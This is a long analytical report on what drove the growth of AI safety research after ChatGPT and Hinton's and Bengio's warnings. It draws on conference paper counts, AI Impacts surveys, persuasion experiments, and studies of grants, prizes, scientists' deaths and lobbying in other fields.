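*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that topics at five large AI conferences tend to change in abrupt jumps. Sudden growth in a topic is therefore not in itself a sign that an outside event caused it.

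Safety's share at the 2023 conferences was already double its share in the previous two years. Researchers submitted most of those papers before the warnings of May 2023 or within days of them, since NeurIPS, the largest of the conferences, takes submissions in May for a meeting in December. So the warnings cannot explain the first doubling. The release of ChatGPT can explain only part of it, because researchers had finished some of the papers before then.

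ICLR in spring 2024, which took submissions in September 2023, was the first big machine-learning conference whose authors had several months to respond to the warnings. If the share of papers about safety rose sharply at NeurIPS in December 2023, that would suggest ChatGPT caused the rise. If the rise began only at ICLR, the warnings would be a more likely cause, though it could also be a delayed response to ChatGPT. The data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* are public and include each paper's conference, so someone could check this quickly.

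#### Choosing a comparison topic

A better test, called difference-in-differences, would compare safety with a topic that benefited equally from ChatGPT but that the warnings gave nobody a reason to study. One candidate is research on making language models cheaper to run. Suppose both topics had 100 papers in the year before the warnings, and a year later safety had 300 and the comparison topic had 200. If the two would otherwise have grown equally, the warnings account for about 100 of the 300 safety papers.

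In Silva's figures, AI ethics' share stayed between 5% and 7% from 2020 to 2025, while AI safety's rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. This difference is weak evidence that something favoured safety in particular, because ethics is a poor comparison topic. Much of ethics concerns fairness and privacy in systems that have little to do with chatbots, so ChatGPT probably gave it less of a boost. Some researchers may also have moved from ethics to safety because of the warnings, which would lower ethics' share while raising safety's and make the warnings' effect look too large.

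Studies of ChatGPT's effect on science show two further difficulties with before-and-after comparisons. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares articles by two groups of researchers before and after ChatGPT's release. It cautions that an article published in 2023 may have been written earlier, and that neither group is a true control because both could use ChatGPT. Almost every AI researcher could likewise have read about Hinton's warnings, so a study of their effect would have a similar problem.

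*Return of the solo author* (2026) deals with uncertain timing by using monthly data and, in some checks, leaving out the months around ChatGPT's release. That works when there is only one event to study. Here it would remove the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, which are the ones that might help distinguish the effects of the two events.

#### What the new papers are about

The subjects of the papers also suggest that changes in the technology played a part. In 2020, 56% of Silva's safety papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025 that had fallen to 33%, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models and testing them for dangers had risen from 18% to 60%. Silva links this shift to the spread of chat models, which is plausible because researchers needed chatbots before they could study how to jailbreak them.

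Few of the papers address the dangers that Hinton and Bengio stressed. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds 101 out of 2,328, or about 4%. If fear of losing control of AI had drawn most of the new authors, there would probably be more papers on how that might happen.

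The conference counts miss much of the work on control and scheming, which appears in blog posts and company reports. Each paper also counts under only one main subject, and someone worried about a takeover might reasonably work on interpretability or alignment training instead. The low counts therefore suggest that the warnings steered few academics to the subjects they described, but the warnings may still have brought people into safety research.

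### Who writes the new papers

Most of the growth comes from people outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Papers without such a link account for about 800 of the 945-paper increase. The true number is a little lower, since *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* estimates that it missed about 10% of the links to organisations.

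MATS led the work on 48 papers and Google DeepMind on 42. Company staff appear more often as co-authors than as leads, with Google DeepMind staff named on 107 papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, far more than any other charitable funder.

Fellowships and grants can directly explain only a small part of the growth in conference papers. The rest could be due to public advocacy, which can reach a professor who has never heard of MATS, but it could equally be due to ChatGPT. Programmes may also have had some indirect influence, for example if an outsider took up a problem that a MATS fellow had made popular.

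Many of the new authors may not stay. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, of whom 1,233 (13%) had more than one paper in the data. That percentage understates how many kept publishing, because an author whose second paper contained even one ethics keyword moved into a mixed category. Among all 20,690 safety and ethics authors, 22% had at least two papers, and some of the rest were newcomers who had not had time to write another. Even so, a count of authors greatly overstates the number of people the field has recruited, which helps explain why there are thousands of authors but McAleese counted only about 600 technical FTEs.

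Nobody seems to have worked out how many of the new authors are students and how many are established researchers who changed topic. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) uses a method that could be applied to this question. It assigns each computer scientist to a subfield every year, according to where most of that person's papers fall, and counts those who change subfield as migrants and those who appear for the first time as new entrants. Applied to safety, this would show whether the growth came from persuading working scientists or from new doctoral students choosing a popular subject. It would miss a professor who spends a third of her time on safety, because her main subfield would stay the same.

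#### Growth by country

The United States still produces the most safety articles by ETO's broad definition, but its output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% |

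Much of this pattern probably reflects where research in general is growing. ETO also tracks research on autonomy, including self-driving vehicles, and this output grew by 28% in the United States and 268% in China over the same years. Safety output therefore grew about 30% more than autonomy output in the United States and 26% more in China. Hinton and Bengio gave most of their warnings in North America, so if these had been the main cause of growth, the difference between the two countries might have been larger. This is weak evidence, because the period starts four years before the warnings, ETO's definition includes a lot of ordinary robustness research, and Chinese scientists also read the international news.

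### What a proper test would need

Settling the question would require the date when each paper first appeared as a preprint or submission, because publication dates don't reliably show which papers were written in the six months between ChatGPT's release and May 2023. The classification should also not depend on fashionable words. If an author who used to write about "robustness" now calls the same work "safety", a model that classifies abstracts may record a change of topic where there was none. One remedy would be to remove such words and classify each paper by its experiments and methods.

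The hardest part is finding researchers who were more exposed to the warnings than others. One could match each person who had written papers with Hinton or Bengio before 2023 with someone in the same subfield and at the same career stage who had not. ChatGPT should have affected both groups about equally. If the co-authors moved into safety more often than their matches after May 2023, but not in the six months before, the warnings probably had some effect. But a private conversation with an old colleague may be more persuasive than a television interview, so the result might not apply to the wider public campaign.

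The study would also have to be large. Suppose that 8% of the co-authors moved into safety, compared with 5% of the others. With 400 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the three-point difference would run from just below zero to about 6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, the interval would be about 1 to 5 points.

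## Surveys and experiments on what moves researchers

In a large 2023 survey, 70% of the AI researchers who responded wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The share was almost as high in 2022, before ChatGPT and the public warnings, and was 72% in late 2024. A change in this opinion therefore probably explains little of the growth in safety's share of papers at leading conferences, which quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Experiments could show what does move researchers, but most have measured only what people think soon after they encounter an argument. No randomised trial seems to have checked what researchers worked on afterwards.

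### What AI researchers want society to do

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the results of the last round in September 2026. It contacts every author it can reach from leading venues, and has covered six venues since the third round, up from two in the first two. It asks some respondents "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", relative to its current priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) defines this as research that aims mainly to minimise the risks of AI systems, rather than to improve their capabilities. Examples include making models easier to interpret, studying existential risk and working on policy.

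The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round.

| Survey | Respondents | Want safety research to have more priority | Machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task by | Median chance of human extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | slightly under 70% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 2047 | 5% |
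| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 2042 | 10% |

Support for giving AI safety research more priority had grown since 2016, but most of the growth came before AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, in which the median respondent already chose "more". Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but as a group they barely changed their answer about safety. Bengio, by contrast, changed his own work after revising his forecast similarly.

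A steady percentage may hide a change in opinion, because the question is about priority relative to the present. Safety research received more money and produced more papers in 2024 than in 2022, so someone who answered "more" in both years may have wanted a higher level the second time. Support may also have become stronger without becoming more common. DailyAI quotes AI Impacts as saying in January 2024 that the answer "much more" was "way up since 2016".

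#### Who answers

Most people AI Impacts invites to its surveys do not reply. In the latest round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 response rate was 15%. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI hadn't opened the survey and would have answered differently.

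That bias would have to be large to overturn the main result. In 2023, 70% of those who replied wanted more safety research. Support among everyone invited would be below half only if fewer than 47% of those who didn't reply wanted more.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some reasons to doubt that the difference was so large. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and respondents were paid, typically $50. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk of extinction, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed safety researchers aren't producing the extinction figure, but it is less direct evidence about the question on research priorities.

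Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $345,000 for the survey, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Open Philanthropy also funds much of the research that respondents were asked about. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please a funder because money for such work is easy to find. More reassuringly, it has kept the questions almost identical since 2016, so any slant in the wording should affect the level of support more than its change over time.

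The latest sample probably has too few people from frontier AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the six venues. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

#### More safety research, but not necessarily slower AI

Researchers who want more safety research disagree about how fast AI should progress. When asked in 2024 which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Portfolio reports that the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% in a year.

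A newer poll suggests that this hasn't changed dramatically. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. With so few respondents, the margin of error is nine or ten percentage points either way, even if Cybernews chose them at random.

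### Wanting more safety research and doing it

AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents which research should shrink to make room for safety, or whether they would give up their own projects, so they can answer "more" without accepting a tradeoff.

Another question in the 2023 survey comes closer to a choice of topic. Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may give you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. They then asked about the resulting problem of alignment:

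- 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field.
- 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI.
- Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

These answers are compatible. A researcher may think a problem is important but too hard for her to make progress on, or that it will be easier to study once more advanced systems exist. She may also think that other people are better suited to it. Bengio gave similar reasons for staying out of safety research before 2023.

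The 70% of researchers who wanted more safety research may have been sincere, even though safety made up only 1.5% of conference papers in 2023. If 30 of 2,000 researchers work on safety and 1,400 want more of it, doubling the safety group requires only 30 more people, or about 2% of its supporters. A recruiter doesn't need to convince the other 600, and would probably do better to find the few supporters who are ready to move.

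Some supporters may also have different research in mind from what Hinton wants. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry, according to Portfolio. The response rate was 4%, and someone can take extinction seriously without naming it as their main worry. Still, a researcher who wants more work on deepfakes may count as a supporter of AI safety research but have no interest in a fellowship on scheming models.

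### What people in the field say brought them in

People who already work on safety have acted on their opinions, so their reasons for joining the field should be more informative. In Coefficient Giving's survey, over 60% credited a specific field-building project, but that figure doesn't show how often they also named a friend, a book, a famous scientist or AI's own progress. MATS asked its alumni how the programme had benefited them but not what had made them apply, so its survey doesn't help here.

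Individual accounts, such as Bengio's and Alexandra Souly's, tend to mix several influences. Two people are too few to rank the influences, and both became successful enough for others to publish their stories.

Memory distorts such accounts too. An engineer might hear Hinton on the radio, search for more information and take a BlueDot course three months later. If a funder asks her three years later what drew her into the field, she will probably name the course, because it took weeks of her time and introduced her to future colleagues. She may have forgotten the interview that started her search. Such surveys could therefore give programmes too much credit and public figures too little. The opposite error can also occur, because a famous name comes easily to mind when a questionnaire lists it.

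Friends and colleagues probably matter more in AI safety than in older fields, because much of the thinking isn't written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with experts in the field, reports that many ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. A chemist who hears a warning about AI can read the papers, but she may need to know someone in the field to learn which problems safety researchers now think are worth her time.

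It would be better to ask people what first made them consider AI safety on the MATS application form, because the question would reach many who never enter the field and their memories would be fresher. Applicants might still flatter the programme by naming its mentors, so MATS would have to hide the answers from whoever selects fellows. Asking the same people again two years later would show how much their accounts had changed.

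### Which readings researchers like

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Researchers can raise objections in a conversation, which they can't do when watching a television interview. But interviews alone don't show what the same people would have thought or done without them. *Resources I send to AI researchers about AI safety* (Gates, 2023) lists material for those who want to read further.

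In 2022 Gates and Collin Burns showed several short introductions to AI safety to randomly chosen authors from three large machine-learning conferences and asked how much they liked and agreed with each one. About 28 people rated each text. Raters preferred texts aimed at machine-learning researchers, which tended to be written by such researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical.

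*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* found that researchers preferred essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, to those by Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risk of an AI takeover. One reader of the paper planned to use the Steinhardt and Gates material from then on.

The popular texts may be easier to agree with because they claim less. Steinhardt's essay barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about extinction. In the discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling*, one participant hoped for material that would persuade machine-learning researchers and state the most pressing concerns directly. Another worried about recruiting people with arguments chosen for their appeal, because someone convinced by a bad argument may do bad research.

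The worry that a technical introduction misleads newcomers is reasonable, but the introduction may simply start from systems they know. A newcomer who begins with a fault in a language model can come to the argument about extinction later, or do useful work on the fault without ever accepting that argument.

The sample was also small. If half of 28 readers agree with a text, the share of all conference authors who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Gates and Burns called their study a pilot, and its results are more useful for deciding what to test next than what to send to thousands of people.

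### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

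*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys of the event's audience. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys, which asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
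|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the effect. People chose among ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide, so the median could jump a whole range when only a few people changed their answers.

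Newcomers' views changed most, which is plausible because they had the most to learn. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have been more willing to say they had known little before. The result for experts amounts to two out of ten people, all self-described experts.

There was no comparison group, and people who have spent an hour with a persuasive speaker may feel obliged to report more worry, even anonymously. Soares also had a stake in the result, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

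The audience is the bigger difficulty for recruitment. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, although another 23 worked in scientific fields outside universities. If newcomers are easier to persuade, a speaker would change more minds in a chemistry department than among people who already follow the debate, but the chemists would need to learn more before they could do safety research.

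Nobody knows whether the new estimates lasted a week or whether anyone acted on them. Offering a sign-up sheet for an introductory course would have been more informative about recruitment than asking people how confident they felt.

### Whether it matters who delivers the message

In Gates and Burns's results, the texts that researchers preferred tended to be technical and written by machine-learning researchers, so either feature might have made them popular. To isolate the effect of an author's prestige, an experimenter would have to give people the same text with different names on it.

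AI Impacts found that survey invitations with different logos and affiliations brought similar response rates. This suggests that the sender's identity makes little difference to whether a researcher takes a survey of about 15 minutes. The finding is weak evidence about the effect of Hinton's name, because none of the logos was likely to impress people as much as a Nobel laureate, and taking a survey is a much smaller commitment than changing research topics.

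A proper trial would be quite cheap. AI Impacts has compiled a list of about 20,000 authors, and an organiser could compile another. Half would receive a letter signed by Hinton, with a short technical problem and an offer of a small research grant. The other half would receive the same letter signed by a safety researcher they had never heard of. Two years later, the organiser would count how many people in each group had applied for the grant and how many had published a safety paper.

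Suppose 5% of the second group published a safety paper and Hinton's signature raised this to 6%. The trial would need about 8,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the list of 20,000 is long enough. If his signature raised the share to 7%, about 2,200 in each group would be enough. A third group that received no letter would show whether either letter was better than none, but splitting the list three ways would leave too few people in each group to detect a one-point effect reliably.

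Colleagues would discuss the letters with one another, which would shrink the measured difference. The trial would also test a personal letter with money attached, whereas most people know Hinton's views from interviews. Even so, it would answer a question that more headcounts and opinion surveys cannot.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Some critics think it would be bad if the warnings persuaded researchers, because attention to a hypothetical catastrophe comes at the expense of harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. An opinion piece in Undark adds that the people who build and profit from AI have a reason to encourage this focus, because they sacrifice much less by talking about a distant threat than by dealing with the harms and costs of their own products.

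Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first part of the argument in experiments with 10,800 members of the public. People who saw apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as alert to its present dangers, and participants consistently gave more weight to bias, misinformation and job losses than to extinction. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

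The finding is easier to believe because Hoes doesn't seem to have hoped for it. She called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom", and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that any bias she had was therefore against people who worry about them.

Hoes and Gilardi's result answers the objection about public concern, since people can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time. It doesn't answer the objection about scientists' choice of topic, because a researcher can't use the same hours to test whether a model deceives its users and to measure whether it discriminates against job applicants. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study researchers or what they work on, and their result has no bearing on whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction.

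In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar outcome rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, the share who thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the share who thought so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. These declines are smaller than we would expect if fear of extinction were driving out other worries, and they could be due to chance or to a different mix of respondents.

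AI Impacts also ran a small experiment inside its 2023 survey. Randomly chosen respondents saw a definition of AI safety research that included reducing bias in AI models, while the others saw the old definition without it. Grace and colleagues found that adding this present harm made no significant difference to how much priority respondents wanted safety research to have, though some may not have noticed one extra example in a list of five.

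Researchers' publications are the best test of the objection. In Silva's conference figures, safety's share of papers rose by about six percentage points between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics lost at most two points, so most of safety's gain, at least four points, came from other AI topics. Ethics might have grown without the warnings, and these figures can't rule that out.

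## Evidence from other sciences on changing research direction

Biomedical scientists want a lot of money to change topic even slightly, and a grant's effect on what they study fades after four or five years. The finding about grants comes from comparing similar applicants who did and didn't win one. No major AI safety fellowship has published such a comparison. Other researchers have studied what happens to a topic after a prize, after the death of its leading scientist, and after lobbying by patients' groups. None of this work is about AI safety, and some of it shows only correlation.

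Suppose a funder offers a physicist $1 million over four years, on top of her existing funding, to move into AI safety. She is 45, has a permanent university post and runs a small group on $150,000 a year. She studies magnets, in particular how the atoms in a metal suddenly line up as it cools. She has heard Hinton's warnings and thinks he may well be right, but she has never trained a language model.

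### How large the grant would have to be

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, often lets scientists propose their own topics. It also runs targeted competitions, some of which set aside $2–3 million for projects on one narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Kyle Myers, a Harvard economist, used these competitions to work out what it costs to change a scientist's direction. He knew how much each one offered, how close its subject was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. If scientists passed up a competition slightly outside their subject and entered one within it that offered less money, the extra money evidently didn't make up for the extra distance. He could estimate from many such choices how much money would be enough.

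Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, concludes that even a small change of topic takes substantial funding. In an earlier account for general readers, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) reports that scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, much more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants.

That is an expected sum, the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. The physicist would need $4 million if her offer is firm, or $20 million if she has to compete and has a one-in-five chance.

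A draft of the study expressed the cost differently. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the final article omits these numbers, so they deserve less trust. But the multiple may suit the physicist better than the dollar amount, because the draft's numbers imply that the scientists started with about $330,000 a year, more than twice what she has.

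| Basis for the estimate | Extra money she would need |
|---|---|
| 30% change, firm offer | $4 million |
| 30% change, one-in-five chance of winning | $20 million |
| Four times her present funds, for four years | $1.8 million |
| What the funder is offering | $1 million |

Under all three estimates, she stays in magnet research. Moving from magnets to AI safety is also surely more than a 30% change, and data from within biomedicine are a poor guide to the cost of leaving a discipline altogether.

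However, these are estimates for typical scientists. Myers notes that 30% changes are common in his data, although a whole competition offers only $2–3 million. Some scientists must therefore move for much less than $4 million, presumably because they already liked the new subject. A recruiter needs to find these exceptions, and the physicist's sympathy for Hinton makes her more likely to be one. Bengio says he changed direction because ChatGPT alarmed him and because he loves his children, and a funder can't supply either motive. Advocacy may therefore work partly by reducing how much a funder has to offer. If so, a grant and a speech together would recruit people whom neither would recruit alone.

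The subject of a competition affected scientists' decisions far more than the money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the competition's subject had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The funder might therefore achieve more by rewording its call than by doubling the grant. A call for research on why neural networks suddenly gain abilities during training would be fairly close to the physicist's work on magnets, while one on how AI agents deceive their supervisors would not. But she might answer the first call with much the same physics under a new title.

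### What happens when the grant ends

Myers also tested whether a grant changes what its winner studies. He compared proposals of equal quality whose chances differed only because of NIH budget limits unrelated to the scientists who wrote them. For example, two proposals might both score 80 out of 100 in different competitions. If one competition can only fund proposals scoring 82 or above and the other can fund those scoring 78 or above, only the second proposal gets a grant.

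The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH had asked for. Both differences faded after four to five years. If the physicist took a grant in January 2027, by 2032 she would probably be doing no more AI safety research than an equally good applicant who had been turned down. She might have gone back to studying magnets, or the other applicant might have found another way into the field. Myers takes the fading as a sign that lasting change needs much larger sums.

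A funder who counted the scientists working in the new field after two years would therefore judge the grant more successful than one who counted after six. Early counts may also overstate the success of fellowships that report where their alumni work a year or two later, although a 24-year-old without an established research topic has less to go back to.

Myers's published article is more favourable to targeted grants than the cost figures suggest. It finds that the greater productivity of the scientists who pursue these grants may more than offset the extra cost of steering them. In the draft, the costs and benefits looked about equal. A funder might reasonably pay $4 million for a physicist who goes on to supervise 20 others, especially when the field is short of supervisors.

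Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change a laboratory's focus. Funders almost always expect research and papers in return. AI safety is unusual because BlueDot pays for the career transition itself, and the mathematicians' semester in California is meant to make the move easier. But BlueDot's grants would suit one person on leave better than the head of a group with students to pay.

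### What a prize does for a topic

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examined 405 prizes in 19 disciplines between 1970 and 2007. It linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had written at least ten papers, 11,539 topics in all. It matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same pace in the ten years before the prize, as measured by papers, citations, newcomers and three other indicators.

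The prizewinning topics pulled ahead of the matched topics in the following year and were still ahead a decade later. By then they were producing 40% more papers. They also attracted 37% more newcomers and 47% more star scientists, defined as the 5% most cited in their discipline.

In the tenth year, about 137 scientists entered a prizewinning topic for every 100 who entered a matched one. About 46% of newcomers to the prizewinning topics were publishing for the first time, which would be 63 of the 137. The other 74 had published before, as the physicist has. If a major prize went to AI safety research and had the average effect, the number of established physicists entering the field each year might rise from 10 to about 14. The physicist would probably not be one of the extra four, but the prize might cost no more than the grant.

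This calculation assumes that the prize causes the growth, which the study doesn't establish. Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as non-causal. Experts on a prize committee may notice that a topic is about to grow before its publication record shows it. They would then choose topics that were going to grow anyway, and matching on the previous ten years wouldn't remove the difference. Results also varied widely around the average, and about 40% of prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches.

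Jin and colleagues tested whether extra funding explained the growth of prizewinning topics, using 2,853 topics with NIH funding. The prizewinning topics got no more NIH money after the prize than before, but still grew faster than the topics they were matched with. This fits Myers's finding that funding has only a weak effect on scientists' research direction, though universities or private donors may have paid for some of the growth.

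Hinton won his Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Tsimerman won his Fields Medal as a number theorist. Based on this study, those topics should have gained. Both men have tried to direct the attention to AI safety instead, but nobody has measured whether a laureate can do that. A prize for AI safety would be more like the prizes in the study. Topics grew most after prizes for recent work and prizes specific to one discipline, while prize money made less difference. Almost all AI safety research is recent, but a new prize would first have to become prestigious.

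### When a leading scientist dies

A famous scientist can also keep people out of a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar subfields where the eminent scientist had not died. The timing of a death usually has little to do with how a subfield is developing, so it is better evidence of cause than the timing of a prize. The results look similar for the 185 scientists who died suddenly.

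After a star scientist's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers beforehand. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers a year, their output would therefore fall from 11 papers to about 9, and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total would rise slightly, and a larger share of the papers would come from people who had not collaborated with the star.

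The new authors came mostly from other fields and were not the star's rivals. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. In some subfields the star's collaborators could still hold newcomers back after the death, particularly where they formed a tight-knit group or had influence over funding and publication.

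Suppose a celebrated researcher invented the standard way of studying what happens inside a neural network, and the physicist thinks ideas from magnetism could replace it. She may decide that trying isn't worth the effort. If she wants to extend his method instead, his fame attracts her because she can hope to work with him. So the two studies of prestige don't really conflict, since a star may attract people who want to build on the star's work and deter those who want to replace it. A newcomer from physics is valuable partly because she might replace the standard method.

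This is a problem for a field that recruits through well-known researchers. Bengio's institute, for instance, is likely to attract people who believe in Scientist AI and may do little for those who think it is a dead end. Famous recruiters can remedy this by inviting competing approaches, as Levine's collection of open problems does by leaving the choice of method to the reader. AI safety also resembles the tight-knit subfields because newcomers depend on insiders for references and conversations.

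Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other sciences. Most biomedical researchers work in small, fairly separate subfields, and they say a star's death might have different effects in pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or in high-energy particle physics, where they are enormous. AI safety is now trying to recruit from mathematics and physics, so the 8.6% is best treated as a reason to look for the same pattern, not as a forecast.

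### Whether lobbying moves public money

Advocates can also ask the government to fund more research and rely on the grants to attract scientists. Patients' groups in the United States do this for rare diseases by lobbying Congress. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015) found that this lobbying has a modest effect on what the NIH funds. Between 1998 and 2008, lobbying helped to increase new funding for rare-disease programmes by 3–15% a year, according to a *Nature* report in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014).

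The study covered 955 diseases, including cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease, according to a press release from NYU Stern. The lobbying worked through "soft earmarks", in which Congress recommends a disease to the NIH without requiring it to spend anything. Hegde told *The Wall Street Journal*, according to an excerpt on NYU Stern's website, that the NIH has to pay attention because it depends on Congress for its budget. Subjects that Congress asks for often become the focus of the NIH's targeted competitions, the kind Myers studied.

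The two studies can therefore be combined, very roughly. If a research programme would have awarded $100 million in new grants, successful lobbying adds $3–15 million. If it takes $4 million to change one scientist's work by 30%, the extra money would change the work of between one and four scientists by that much. By the same estimate, the National Science Foundation's $10 million a year for AI safety research would grow by $300,000 to $1.5 million. The upper figure would pay for the physicist's grant, with $500,000 left over.

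Even the 3–15% may not all be due to lobbying. Hegde and Sampat found more lobbying for diseases with a heavier burden and better scientific opportunities, and those diseases might have gained funding anyway.

The patients' groups also differed from Hinton in asking for more money for a particular disease, and in asking a body with power over the funding agency. Telling a television audience that AI may take over is not a request for funding. Bengio's approach to Canada and Germany was closer to the patients' method, and the offer of up to C$300 million suggests that a specific proposal can increase funding by far more than a few per cent. But this is a single success, and the ministers had their own reasons for supporting it.

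Advocacy for one research field may take money from others. Virginia Hughes reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2013 that disease advocacy becomes a zero-sum game when research budgets shrink, and that some scientists feared it would undermine the leadership of public funding bodies. The advocacy groups replied that they wanted funds distributed fairly according to public health need, and denied that they were competing outright with one another. If the computer science budget stays fixed, a larger share for AI safety means a smaller one for other fields, such as databases, though AI safety advocates might give the same reply as the disease groups.

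### How her first papers would do

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill and colleagues measured how far new work departs from its authors' earlier research. They found that impact declines as the distance grows, an effect they call the pivot penalty. Their finding suggests that if a physicist who studies magnets accepts funding to work on AI safety, her first papers in the new field will have less impact than further papers on magnets would have had.

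A scientist who moves from studying magnets to AI safety might find that fewer of her papers attract wide attention at first. She doesn't know which results everyone in AI safety takes for granted, so she may spend six months rediscovering one of them. She also has no collaborators in the field to tell her that a problem is hopeless. To use invented numbers, if three of her last 20 papers on magnets attracted wide attention, perhaps only one of her first 20 on AI safety will.

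*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version of the paper, praised its data and the breadth of its method but raised several concerns. The reviewer noted that the rewards of a move may come at a different time. If a physicist's papers take ten years to attract citations, an early count would make the penalty look larger than it is. The reviewer also objected that the analysis relied on journals instead of fields. A researcher can start using different journals without changing her subject much, and journals' own preferences change. The reviewer also thought that the paper said too little about the benefits of moving.

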